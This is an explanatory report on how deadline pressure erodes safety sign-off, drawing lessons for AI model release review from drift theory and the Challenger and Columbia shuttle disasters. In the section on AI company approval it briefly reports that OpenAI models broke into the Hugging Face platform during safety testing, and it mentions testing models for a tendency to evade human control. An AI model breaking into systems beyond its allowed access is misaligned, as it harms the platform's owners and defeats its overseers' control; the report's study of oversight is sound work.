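# Schedule pressure and weakened safety sign-off: engineering precedents for AI oversight

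## What a safety sign-off is and how a deadline can weaken it

A safety sign-off is a formal, recorded decision by a named person or body that a product is safe enough for its next step. An airliner needs one before it carries passengers, and a medicine needs one before it goes on sale. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have adopted something similar for each new model. In several well-documented disasters, people held the safety review, signed off and went ahead, and investigators later concluded that a deadline had weakened the review. This cause is usually called schedule pressure, meaning any incentive, stated or not, to finish a review by a date chosen for reasons other than safety.

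A safety sign-off is a point where work stops until a particular person has reviewed the evidence and accepted it. The evidence may be test results or a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Required stops matter because large projects have momentum: parts arrive, crews move on to the next job and customers make plans. The signature itself doesn't make the system safer, so a sign-off is useful only because the signer might refuse to give it.

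That is a real possibility only if four conditions are met. People need time to gather the evidence. The reviewer must be able to refuse, and a refusal must stop the work. Somebody must set the standard before the results come in. The testers' findings must reach the person who signs.

An invented example shows how a deadline can damage each of these. A firm is installing a lift in a new hospital wing that opens on the first of the month. Before anyone rides in the lift, the firm's inspector must sign a form confirming that the lift has made 1,000 emergency stops under full load, each within 30 centimetres. The crew can do 100 stops a day, so the test takes ten days. The brake arrives late, leaving only four days before the wing opens.

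The crew does only 400 stops, so any wear that would have shown up at the 700th goes undetected. The inspector could refuse to sign, but the inspector's boss is the project manager, who promised the hospital its date. On the third day a few stops come out at 33 centimetres, over the limit of 30. Someone suggests a limit of 35, because hospital lifts rarely run full. That limit may be sensible, but nobody proposed it until the brake had missed 30. A technician also smells burning at stop 310 and writes it in the log. The summary sheet for the inspector has no place to record this, so it reads "400 stops completed, all within limits", and the inspector signs.

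Nobody in this example lied, and the firm has its sign-off form. Repairing one of the four kinds of damage does not repair the others. For example, six more days of testing would not help an inspector who cannot refuse to sign, and a fully independent inspector would still be reading the same summary sheet.

Suppose the inspector had hesitated. The project manager could have asked "What shows that the brake is safe?" or "What shows that it isn't?" The choice of question determines whether the burden of proof falls on those who want to proceed or those who object. After 1,000 stops, the choice hardly matters, since the evidence will probably support the same answer either way. After 400, nobody can show that the brake is safe or that it is unsafe, so whoever has the burden of proof loses. When a deadline leaves too little evidence to settle the question, the burden of proof decides the outcome.

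The burden can also shift without anyone announcing it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with the organizations behind three earlier disasters and argues that pressure to produce shifts the burden step by step onto those who urge caution. It adds that an organization can complete every safety process and still drift toward failure, because the drift happens through those same processes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons for AI from a wider set of accidents and describes a related hazard, in which people come to perform risk management for its own sake, whether or not it reduces risk.

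### Rasmussen's model of drift

Safety sign-off in real organizations usually weakens over a longer period than the lift firm's one bad week. The standard account of how this happens comes from Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher at Risø National Laboratory. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) wanted to explain accidents without looking for the person who made the last mistake.

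In Rasmussen's model, everyday work moves around inside a space with three edges. Beyond the first the company goes broke, beyond the second the workload is more than the staff will bear, and beyond the third the work stops being safe. No instruction settles every detail, so people have a good deal of freedom inside the space and keep trying small variations in how they work. Rasmussen compares this to Brownian motion, the random jitter of molecules in a gas. Two pressures give the variations a direction. Management pushes for lower cost, which moves the work away from the first edge, and staff look for ways to save effort, which moves it away from the second. Both tend to carry the work toward the third edge, and Rasmussen expects "a systematic migration" in that direction.

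Nobody notices a violation along the way partly because small departures from the rules are ordinary, so one more does not stand out. Civil servants can strike simply by following the rules, because their normal work depends on departing from them. Even in nuclear plants, researchers have repeatedly found operators modifying their instructions, often for sensible reasons.

Designers of hazardous systems build in several defences, so that if one fails another will hold. Rasmussen points out that breaching a single defence therefore has no visible effect. The person who does it gets no warning, and may reasonably conclude that the precaution was excessive. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the way such a departure comes to count as normal because nothing bad has followed it yet. Whether a shortcut is safe also depends on which other defences other people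 have already weakened. Suppose the hospital lift has a separate device that catches the car if the brake fails. It seems reasonable to the brake crew to cut its test short because the catching device is there, and to the maintenance crew to inspect that device less often because the brake is new.

Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. The causes lay in ship design, cargo, passenger numbers, harbour berths and scheduling. People in different departments and companies, at different times, were each trying to save money or time in their own part of the work, and none of them could see the whole operation. Rasmussen thinks that if an extra precaution had prevented the particular error that set off the accident, another error would very likely have set it off later.

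Rasmussen's model is a sketch. Its axes have no units, and it gives no way to measure how close an organization is to the edge. Rasmussen supports it with court reports on Zeebrugge, Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. These all ended in disaster, so we cannot tell from them how many organizations drifted the same way without harm. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own three cases, which they say show how the dynamics operate but not how often they end in failure. The model explains how competent people could sincerely sign a bad form much better than it predicts when doing so will lead to harm.

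Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins help for long, because people adapt and use them up, and thinks safety campaigns work only while someone keeps pushing them. He considers it more promising to identify the boundary of safe operation explicitly and make it visible to the people working near it. A sign-off against a fixed standard is one way to do this. But reviewers cost money and reviews take effort, so the sign-off is subject to the same pressures as the work it checks.

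### How an AI company approves a new model

Companies train modern AI models on vast amounts of data rather than programming their behaviour line by line, so they have to test a model after training to learn much of what it can do. In this report, a model generation is a newly trained or substantially retrained model that needs its own safety evidence, not an interface change such as a new button in a chatbot app.

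The leading AI companies follow roughly the same steps to release a model. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems, and for a tendency to evade human control. Sometimes outside organizations also run tests. Internal reviewers then compare the results with the company's safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and what safeguards each result requires. Senior executives decide whether to release the model. The company publishes a system card with the model, reporting the tests and the reasons for release.

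The framework serves the same purpose as the 30-centimetre limit for the lift, and the executives, like the inspector, decide whether the limit has been met. The executives also have the strongest interest in meeting the release date.

Some of this is now law in parts of the United States. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares statutes in California, New York and Illinois. California's took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois begin in January 2028. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Before deploying a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a report summarizing their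 assessment of catastrophic risk and the role outside evaluators played. Illinois defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

These laws largely let companies decide what the standard contains. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the California law, describes the state as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. This approach is defensible when technology moves quickly. Rasmussen observed in 1997 that management changes more slowly than technology and regulation more slowly still, with detailed American safety rules typically taking six to ten years to write. But the approach also lets each company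 set its own limit and revise it, provided it publishes the change.

A sign-off before public release comes after the company has trained the model, tested it and perhaps used it internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, saying that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". If Hobbhahn is right, even a flawless release review would come too late to address some of the risk.

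### Outside testing by consent

Outside testers of American AI models have mostly needed developers' goodwill to get access, whereas a lift inspector from a public authority does not need the builder's. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios in July 2026. Some testers said they were getting days with a model before release instead of the weeks they used to get. Several testers often share one capped connection to the model, so they run out of capacity before they can finish a thorough evaluation. Chan thought these problems came from relying on voluntary access.

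The federal government has since become more involved, though its arrangements with developers are still voluntary. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary government review of new models. The White House finalized the testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September, so outsiders could not check whether anyone was following it. Late that month six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord promising independent audits and review by a board committee. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing the accord.

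In early December the six agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to set minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Government testers also have a problem with independence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre, a nominally independent division, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

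Illinois has gone furthest of the three states, requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. According to Latham & Watkins, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. This is a real change, but its value as a sign-off is limited because the auditor judges whether the company has complied with the Act, not whether a particular model is safe. An auditor who reports once a year will also see most releases after they have happened. None of the three state laws requires an outsider's approval before a release. In aviation's delegated certification, a regulator lets a manufacturer's own employees make compliance findings on its behalf, but the authority to approve at least starts with the regulator.

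### When models arrive faster than reviews

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full safety review takes ten weeks and a new model is ready every six. One team reviewing the models in order falls four weeks further behind with each model. The fifth leaves review 26 weeks after it was ready, with four newer ones already waiting, a delay no company would put up with for long.

An AI company under schedule pressure could hire more reviewers or hold its models back, but both are expensive. It could also shorten the reviews or rely on evidence about the last model instead of testing the new one. These options save money immediately, while any harm they do may stay invisible for years. On Rasmussen's account, pressure would tend to push the company toward them. Reusing evidence is not always wrong, since a lightly retrained model may behave much like its predecessor, but the tests are partly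 meant to establish how similar the two are. Barkett and colleagues want companies to treat earlier successful deployments as "precedent rather than proof" and to gather new evidence for each more capable generation.

When new models arrive faster than anyone can validate them, lost testing time is the easiest failure to spot from outside, because testers can count their days, and some already report having fewer. Outsiders have much more trouble learning whether a reviewer inside an AI company can refuse to sign off, whether the company changed a limit after the results came in, or what the executives had read when they decided. The older engineering disasters are useful here because investigators could question the engineers and read their memos.

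## The Challenger launch decision, 1986

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch from Florida on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. President Reagan appointed the Rogers Commission, led by former secretary of state William Rogers, to investigate. The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published that June, reprints so much testimony that a reader can follow the argument on the night before the launch almost hour by hour.

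NASA had a demanding sign-off procedure, the Flight Readiness Review. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready. Managers at NASA's field centres then endorsed the certificates, and Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, reviewed them. Jesse Moore, who ran space flight at headquarters, chaired the final review. For Challenger, every step took place on schedule. Morton Thiokol, which made the booster motors, signed on 9 January, and the final review followed on 15 January. The Commission found no mention in several inches of review papers of trouble with the type of joint that failed, although engineers at Thiokol and NASA had been writing about it since 1977.

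### The joint and its seals

Each motor consisted of four stacked steel cases full of solid fuel. The lower rim of each case slid into a groove on the case below, and two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the joint. Putty on the inside kept the heat away from the rubber. At ignition, rising pressure was supposed to push the primary ring into the gap between the metal surfaces. If that ring failed to seal, the secondary ring was supposed to seal the gap in the same way.

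In 1977 engineers tested a case by filling it with water at one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. They expected the metal walls of the joint to press together, but the walls bent apart by as much as 0.052 inches. This "joint rotation" meant the rings had to spring outward quickly to follow the moving metal. Thiokol later estimated that the secondary ring would seal during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, was less likely to seal during the next 160, and had only a slight chance after that.

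Cold makes rubber stiffer and slower to spring back. In 1985 Thiokol squeezed a piece of O-ring between two plates, then moved the plates apart about as fast as the joint opened. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. The test did not reproduce a launch, because in flight gas pressure would also push on the rubber, but it clearly showed that the rubber recovered more slowly at lower temperatures.

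NASA originally classified the joint as having a backup. In December 1982, managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had rotated. They moved the joint to "Criticality 1", meaning that one failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such systems, so officials approved a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers told the Rogers Commission that they had still believed the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases.

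### How the damage became acceptable

Hot gas was not supposed to reach the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring, but the final review for the next flight did not cover the damage. In February 1984, gas damaged two joints on a single flight. This time engineers calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held pressure. Marshall treated the difference as a safety margin, and the flights continued. Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches.

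The physicist Richard Feynman objected to this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report. NASA officials had said that erosion one-third of the way to failure left "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge still stands, but its designers did not expect any crack, so they no longer understand how it behaves, and it has no safety factor left.

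A safety check probably caused some of the damage. Technicians blew air between the rings to confirm that they sealed. The air could punch holes in the putty, and hot gas later reached the rubber through them. One flight in nine had shown damage in the joints between cases before NASA raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch in early 1984, and more than half did afterwards. Thiokol and NASA knew about the holes but kept the higher pressure because it tested the seal more reliably.

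In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch until then. Hot gas blew past the primary rings in two joints and left soot that Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, described as black like coal. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made the leak more likely and that it could happen again on the next flight, but rated the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". An 18-page briefing on the problem was cut to a single chart, which omitted temperature, before it reached headquarters.

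Then, on a flight that April, a primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed. Gas burned away 0.171 inches of it, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and began to erode the secondary ring. In July, Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint, which barred flights until the problem was solved or someone gave sufficient reason to fly with it. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and neither Moore nor Aldrich knew that it existed.

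Five days before Challenger's launch, Marshall staff marked the problem "closed" in their tracking system at Thiokol's request, so the January review had no open constraint on its list. Mulloy called the entry a mistake. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, told the Commission he had proposed the closure "because I was asked to do it," although he was still working on a repair.

By then, some engineers were badly worried. In July 1985, Boisjoly warned Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, that a failure could kill people. In October, Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, opened a report with the word "HELP!" He wanted to stop shipping motors until someone fixed the joint, but admitted that he had said so only to people who could not make that decision.

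### The teleconference of 27 January

High crosswinds had stopped a launch attempt on 27 January, and the forecast for launch time the next morning was 26°F (−3°C). At Thiokol's plant in Utah, Ebeling gathered the engineers, who agreed that this was far outside the range of their data. Ebeling then rang Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. McDonald asked for a recommendation from the engineers, not from programme managers.

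A short first call took place at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time. Judson Lovingood, deputy head of Marshall's shuttle office, understood Thiokol to be asking for a delay and suggested warning Aldrich. Stanley Reinartz, who ran the office, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into, and did not pass them on to Aldrich.

The main call began at 8:45 p.m. with about 30 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. According to the Rogers Commission, nobody thought to invite a safety representative. Mulloy told the commission that nobody recorded the call either (*Hearings of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, 1986), so the following account relies on notes and memory.

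Thiokol's engineers went through about 14 charts, some of them handwritten. Boisjoly said that sealing the gap with cold rubber was like shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Someone pointed out that soot had got past the rings on a flight at 75°F as well as the one at 53°F. Boisjoly answered that there had been much more at 53°F, but he had no numbers when pressed for them. Lund then presented the recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which they had flown.

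Mulloy asked Joseph Kilminster, who headed Thiokol's booster programmes, for a decision, and Kilminster would not recommend a launch. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data were inconclusive and that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of the flight. The press later quoted him as asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy accepted that he might have used some of those words. He explained that a 53°F limit could have grounded the shuttle until spring and so deserved careful thought.

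At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but Thiokol muted its end for half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, walked up to the executives and sketched the joint again, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both gave up when nobody responded. In Boisjoly's later account, *A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation Not to Launch*, Mason asked quietly whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives (Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins) made the decision without the engineers.

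The executives did have an argument for launching. Mason said the discussion had clarified that an O-ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. The executives concluded that the primary ring could withstand three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that if it failed to seal, the secondary ring was in position to do so. Neither point addressed the engineers' worry that cold rubber would not move fast enough to seal.

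When the call resumed at 11 p.m., Kilminster read out the reasons for launching. Reinartz asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. McDonald, by his own account, refused to sign it. Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it at 11:45 p.m. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that he did not know of anyone asking McDonald to sign, and that Kilminster signed all such papers anyway. McDonald kept arguing for a delay after the call, citing the O-rings, rough seas where ships were to recover the boosters, and ice on the launch pad. NASA's managers replied that these were not his concern and that they would pass his objections on as advice.

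Around midnight Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. Mulloy told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern but that it had been resolved. Lucas saw the signed fax and took the matter no further. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. Thomas said that with that information "we wouldn't have launched". During the morning an inspection team measured about 8°F on the surface of the right-hand booster near its lower end. The lower joint of that booster later leaked. The team did not report the reading because no launch rule covered surface temperature.

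Lund had trouble explaining why he had changed his mind when told to put on his management hat. He testified that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He realized only days later that the roles had switched. Boisjoly described the same reversal of the burden of proof. The engineers could not have proved that cold would make the joints fail, because even on the day of the disaster five of the six such joints on the two boosters held, as Feynman pointed out at the hearing.

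### The goal of 24 flights a year

The shuttle flew nine times in 1985, and NASA was aiming for 24 flights a year. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) concluded that this drive had put pressure on the whole agency and "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations". The committee also held Congress and the White House responsible, because both had wanted a reliable schedule at internationally competitive prices. NASA's contracts mostly rewarded meeting cost and schedule. At the launch site, key staff worked strings of 11- and 12-hour days, and fatigue contributed to a dangerous incident on the flight just before Challenger. NASA knew the booster joint needed work, but chose a 27-month repair programme and kept flying in the meantime.

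The goal also came up during the teleconference. McDonald told the Rogers Commission that someone from NASA had asked how the shuttle could ever fly 24 times a year from Vandenberg, a California base where early mornings were often 53°F. A limit of 53°F would have caused far more than one day's delay.

It is harder to show that this pressure moved the four executives. Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him, and he and Lund both remembered a calm discussion of the facts, though both had an interest in saying so. The Commission did not accept their version and found that Thiokol had reversed itself at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". This is an inference, though a reasonable one, from the order of events. Marshall objected, half an hour passed with no new test results, and Thiokol changed its answer.

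### Overruled engineers or an accepted risk

The official inquiries describe managers who overrode their engineers under pressure. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, sums up the Commission's view that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and so failed to prevent a predictable accident.

Diane Vaughan began with much the same suspicion. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her explaining that her test for misconduct was whether people had broken rules. After years in the archives, she argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that most of the supposed violations broke no rules. NASA's rules allowed waivers, and many other shuttle parts had one. In her account, managers followed procedure, without knowingly gambling with the crew's lives, in an organization that had already redefined the risk.

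Vaughan describes the normalization of deviance as a cycle. Engineers find something the design did not predict. They treat it as a possible danger, study it, find an explanation and a safety margin, and formally record the risk as acceptable. After the shuttle flies and returns, engineers start the next review from the new standard, so they no longer treat a similar O-ring burn as a surprise. The warnings were also hard to interpret because flights with damage were often followed by flights without it.

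Vaughan's second idea, structural secrecy, explains why senior officials did not step in. Each level of a large organization sees a summary of what the level below it knows. A warning about temperature can disappear when 18 pages are condensed into one, even if nobody hides anything. Marshall's booster office did not log O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the system meant to alert Aldrich never did. Vaughan also includes schedule pressure in her account, but as a condition that everyone took for granted. People met the schedule and followed the rules, and saw no conflict between the two.

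The years before 1986 fit Vaughan's account well. Engineers took part in accepting the O-ring damage. Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that test results had made him comfortable with continuing to fly in normal conditions, and McDonald sent NASA the request to close the O-ring problem in December 1985. The House committee found that the Flight Readiness Review had followed established procedure and that no one had suggested grounding the fleet. It disagreed with the Commission about the underlying fault, which it thought was years of poor technical judgement rather than poor communication, since all levels of shuttle management had received information about the joint. Headquarters had a detailed briefing in August 1985, which ended with a recommendation that it was safe to fly.

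The official version is better supported for the last evening before the launch. No engineer in Utah spoke in favor of launching, according to Boisjoly, and the executives left the engineers out of the decision. Lund and Boisjoly both testified that the engineers were asked to prove the launch was dangerous, the opposite of normal practice. That is hard to reconcile with the view that people were simply following the rules. The House committee also thought that Reinartz might have broken NASA's written policy by not reporting the teleconference to Moore.

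Vaughan's account helps explain how Mulloy could sincerely believe he was being rigorous. Marshall's engineers were used to challenging whatever a contractor proposed, and Hardy testified that the discussion was no different from many earlier ones. Until then, Thiokol had always been defending a recommendation to fly. When it recommended a delay, the same habit of demanding numbers put the burden of proof on the people urging caution, perhaps without anyone intending it. I don't think this explains the half hour on mute, when Thiokol's executives set aside their own engineers' advice.

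### What 24 successful flights could show

Mulloy reminded the Commission that the shuttle had flown successfully 24 times under the existing launch rules. How reassuring should that record have been?

Suppose every flight has the same chance p of disaster, independently of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A high value of p becomes hard to believe once it would make the clean record a rare stroke of luck, and statisticians commonly draw that line at 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still compatible with the record, known as the 95% upper bound:

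p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 24 the answer is about 11.7%. The clean record therefore ruled out a loss rate higher than about one in eight or nine flights, but not any lower rate.

Feynman found that working engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. The 24 earlier flights without a loss gave little evidence for one estimate over the other. The chance of such a record is 79% if the risk is 1 in 100, and almost 100% if it is 1 in 100,000. NASA would have needed 299 flights without a loss to show with 95% confidence that the risk was no higher than 1 in 100. Showing the same for management's figure would have taken about 300,000 flights, or some 12,500 years at 24 flights a year.

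Feynman looked for better evidence in the history of solid-fuel rockets, which had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. He thought a mature design might fail only once in 50 flights, and one built with special care perhaps slightly less than once in 100. Management, he wrote, had exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy". NASA lost two shuttles in the program's 135 flights, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, or about 1 in 68.

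The formula also applies only if the flights are alike, and Challenger's last launch was much colder than the 24 before it. Its O-rings were at about 31°F, and no earlier flight had launched with them below 53°F. For a launch that cold, n was zero and the clean record gave no bound. Even if we count the four flights at 63°F or below as similar, the upper bound is 53%.

The damage on earlier flights was more informative than their safe return. On the night of the teleconference, managers compared only the flights with damaged rings, which were scattered between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. The Rogers Commission also included the undamaged flights. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damage in the joints between cases, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all fall among the seven damaged ones only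 about once in 300 times. This is a strong hint that temperature mattered, though the figure somewhat overstates the case because the dividing line was chosen after seeing the data.

In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from the 23 flights whose boosters had been recovered to model how the chance of damage varied with temperature. They estimated that the risk of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F was at least 13%. Waiting for 60°F would have cut that lower estimate to 2%. The clean record had supposedly ruled out a risk of 11.7%, but it came from warmer days, so it doesn't contradict their estimate for 31°F.

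### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, who writes on the display of data, thought clearer charts might have prevented the launch. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he argued that Thiokol's engineers had reached the right conclusion but obscured the evidence for it. None of their charts plotted damage against temperature for every flight. Tufte drew the missing graph, which showed damage rising as the temperature fell and a wide gap with no data between the coldest previous flight and the forecast for Challenger.

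Boisjoly replied in a 2002 article with the philosopher Wade Robison and two others. They said that the engineers did not have all the temperatures that night and so could not have drawn Tufte's graph. They also objected that the graph mixed O-ring temperatures with air temperatures and combined different kinds of damage in one score, although the engineers' main worry was gas getting past a ring before it sealed.

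Boisjoly and his co-authors make the stronger case about what the engineers could have done in a few hours, but Tufte is right about the kind of evidence that was missing. The objection that hurt Thiokol's argument most was the soot on the 75°F flight, and a count of all the flights would have largely answered it. NASA and Thiokol had a year after the 53°F flight to make that count, and the Commission found that neither had done so.

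I doubt that even a perfect graph would have met the demand Lund described. If the risk was near 13%, Challenger would probably have survived a launch at 31°F, and nobody could have proved that it wouldn't. If Marshall had asked Thiokol to show that the launch was safe, a 13% risk would have been more than enough to stop it.

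## Safety review at NASA after Challenger and in the US Navy's submarine programme

NASA took 32 months to redesign the booster joint after the Challenger disaster, and the shuttle flew again in September 1988. It also reorganized its safety review. The Rogers Commission had found that managers at one field centre kept serious problems to themselves, so NASA moved control of the shuttle programme from the Johnson Space Center to headquarters and opened a safety office there. The Commission wanted this office to have "direct authority" over safety work across the agency. NASA did not give it that authority, and each centre's safety staff still reported to the centre's director.

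On 1 February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up 16 minutes before its scheduled landing, killing all seven people aboard. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing. During re-entry, hot air entered through the hole and melted the wing from inside. In the part titled *Why The Accident Occurred*, the Board concluded that NASA had returned to several of its pre-Challenger habits, including schedule pressure and a "silent safety program".

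### How the reforms wore away

By early 1991 NASA was trying to cut shuttle costs by 3 to 5% a year, partly because some people thought it had added too many layers of inspection after Challenger. The programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power over a decade, and its workforce fell from about 30,000 in 1993 to 17,500 in 2002. In 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of early space flight, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended much less NASA oversight and a smaller safety organization. The independent Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel replied that this assumption "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps".

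NASA took Kraft's advice and handed a private company, United Space Alliance, much of the work of preparing and flying the shuttle, including many inspections. The company could keep 35% of any money it saved if it met certain safety conditions. In 1996 NASA also moved control of the programme back to Johnson. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the shuttle programme at headquarters, objected that this restored the flawed structure of the years before Challenger, and resigned when he lost the argument.

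Each change was easier to defend than all of them together. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no evidence that consolidating the contracts had by itself made the shuttle more dangerous, and a 1994 review concluded that the early cuts came mostly from greater efficiency. The shuttle also kept returning safely, and in September 2001 a senior NASA official told Congress that the agency had cut the risk by more than a factor of five.

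The flight record could not confirm that. The shuttle made 87 safe flights between Challenger and Columbia. By the formula used for Challenger, that rules out only loss rates above about 3.4% per flight. If the true risk was one in 50 per flight, a figure Congress's Office of Technology Assessment used in 1989, NASA still had a 17% chance of 87 safe flights in a row.

### A date for Node 2

In 2001 the International Space Station was $4 billion over budget. The White House cut it back to a smaller design called "core complete" and said it would consider anything larger only after NASA showed it could keep to a budget and schedule. Sean O'Keefe, then a White House budget official, told Congress that this "places the burden of proof on NASA performance". A week later President Bush nominated him to run NASA. The agency's engineers would soon face a burden of proof as well, when they had to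 show that a shuttle was in danger.

NASA planned to launch Node 2, a connecting module and the last American piece of the smaller station, on 19 February 2004. By late summer 2002 several earlier flights had slipped but NASA had kept the launch date, so it had to fit ten flights into less than 16 months. Managers received a screen saver that counted down the seconds to the launch. In December an outside task force warned of "significant risk" in the Node 2 schedule.

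Cowing (2003), in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, quotes Admiral Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, as saying that every manager denied any schedule pressure, while workers "to a person" reported a lot of it. Managers who cannot see the pressure will not correct for it when they read a safety report.

### How foam became an accepted risk

The shuttle's design rules did not allow foam to fall from the tank during launch. Parts of the orbiter's heat shield were so fragile that light pressure from a thumbnail left a mark. Foam still fell, and after Columbia's first flight in 1981, technicians replaced more than 300 damaged tiles. Engineers said that they would have struggled to clear the shuttle for launch if they had known this would happen.

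When a flight revealed a problem, officials could log it as an "in-flight anomaly", which someone had to resolve or prove harmless before the next launch. For years they closed foam anomalies by repairing the tiles or by making small holes in the foam to let out trapped gas. In 1992 a shuttle flew for the first time with such an anomaly still open. That year one NASA office classed foam damage as an "accepted risk", while another decided that it was not a safety issue. People gradually used the two labels interchangeably, although only the first meant that there was a danger. The Board cited Vaughan's term, the normalization of deviance, for this history.

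During a shuttle launch on 7 October 2002, a chunk of foam measuring 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off near the struts joining the tank to the orbiter and gouged the insulation on a booster. The group that studied launch photographs recommended logging an anomaly. A meeting chaired by Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, declined to do so, although NASA had logged one every previous time it noticed foam missing from that spot. The meeting instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to fly on 10 November. The deadline later slipped past the planned return of Columbia, the shuttle due to fly after that.

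The readiness review for the November flight was on 31 October. The tank project argued that the tank was safe because no foam loss had yet endangered a shuttle. It also cited an unchanged design, although the design had changed. Headquarters safety staff added an estimate that the same area had a 99% chance of keeping its foam. They based this on one loss in 122 chances, counting both sides of the tank on 61 flights, although only the left side had ever shed foam. Their count started after the previous loss they knew of. The Board counted seven losses on the left side in 72 flights with usable pictures, including Columbia's last, or about one in ten. At that rate, the chance of at least one more loss in the next two flights was nearly one in five.

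O'Connor, who had returned to NASA in 2002 as head of safety, questioned the tank project's reasoning at the review. After some discussion, the participants changed the label from "not a safety-of-flight issue" to "accepted risk". They then signed the certificate without requiring any change to the tank.

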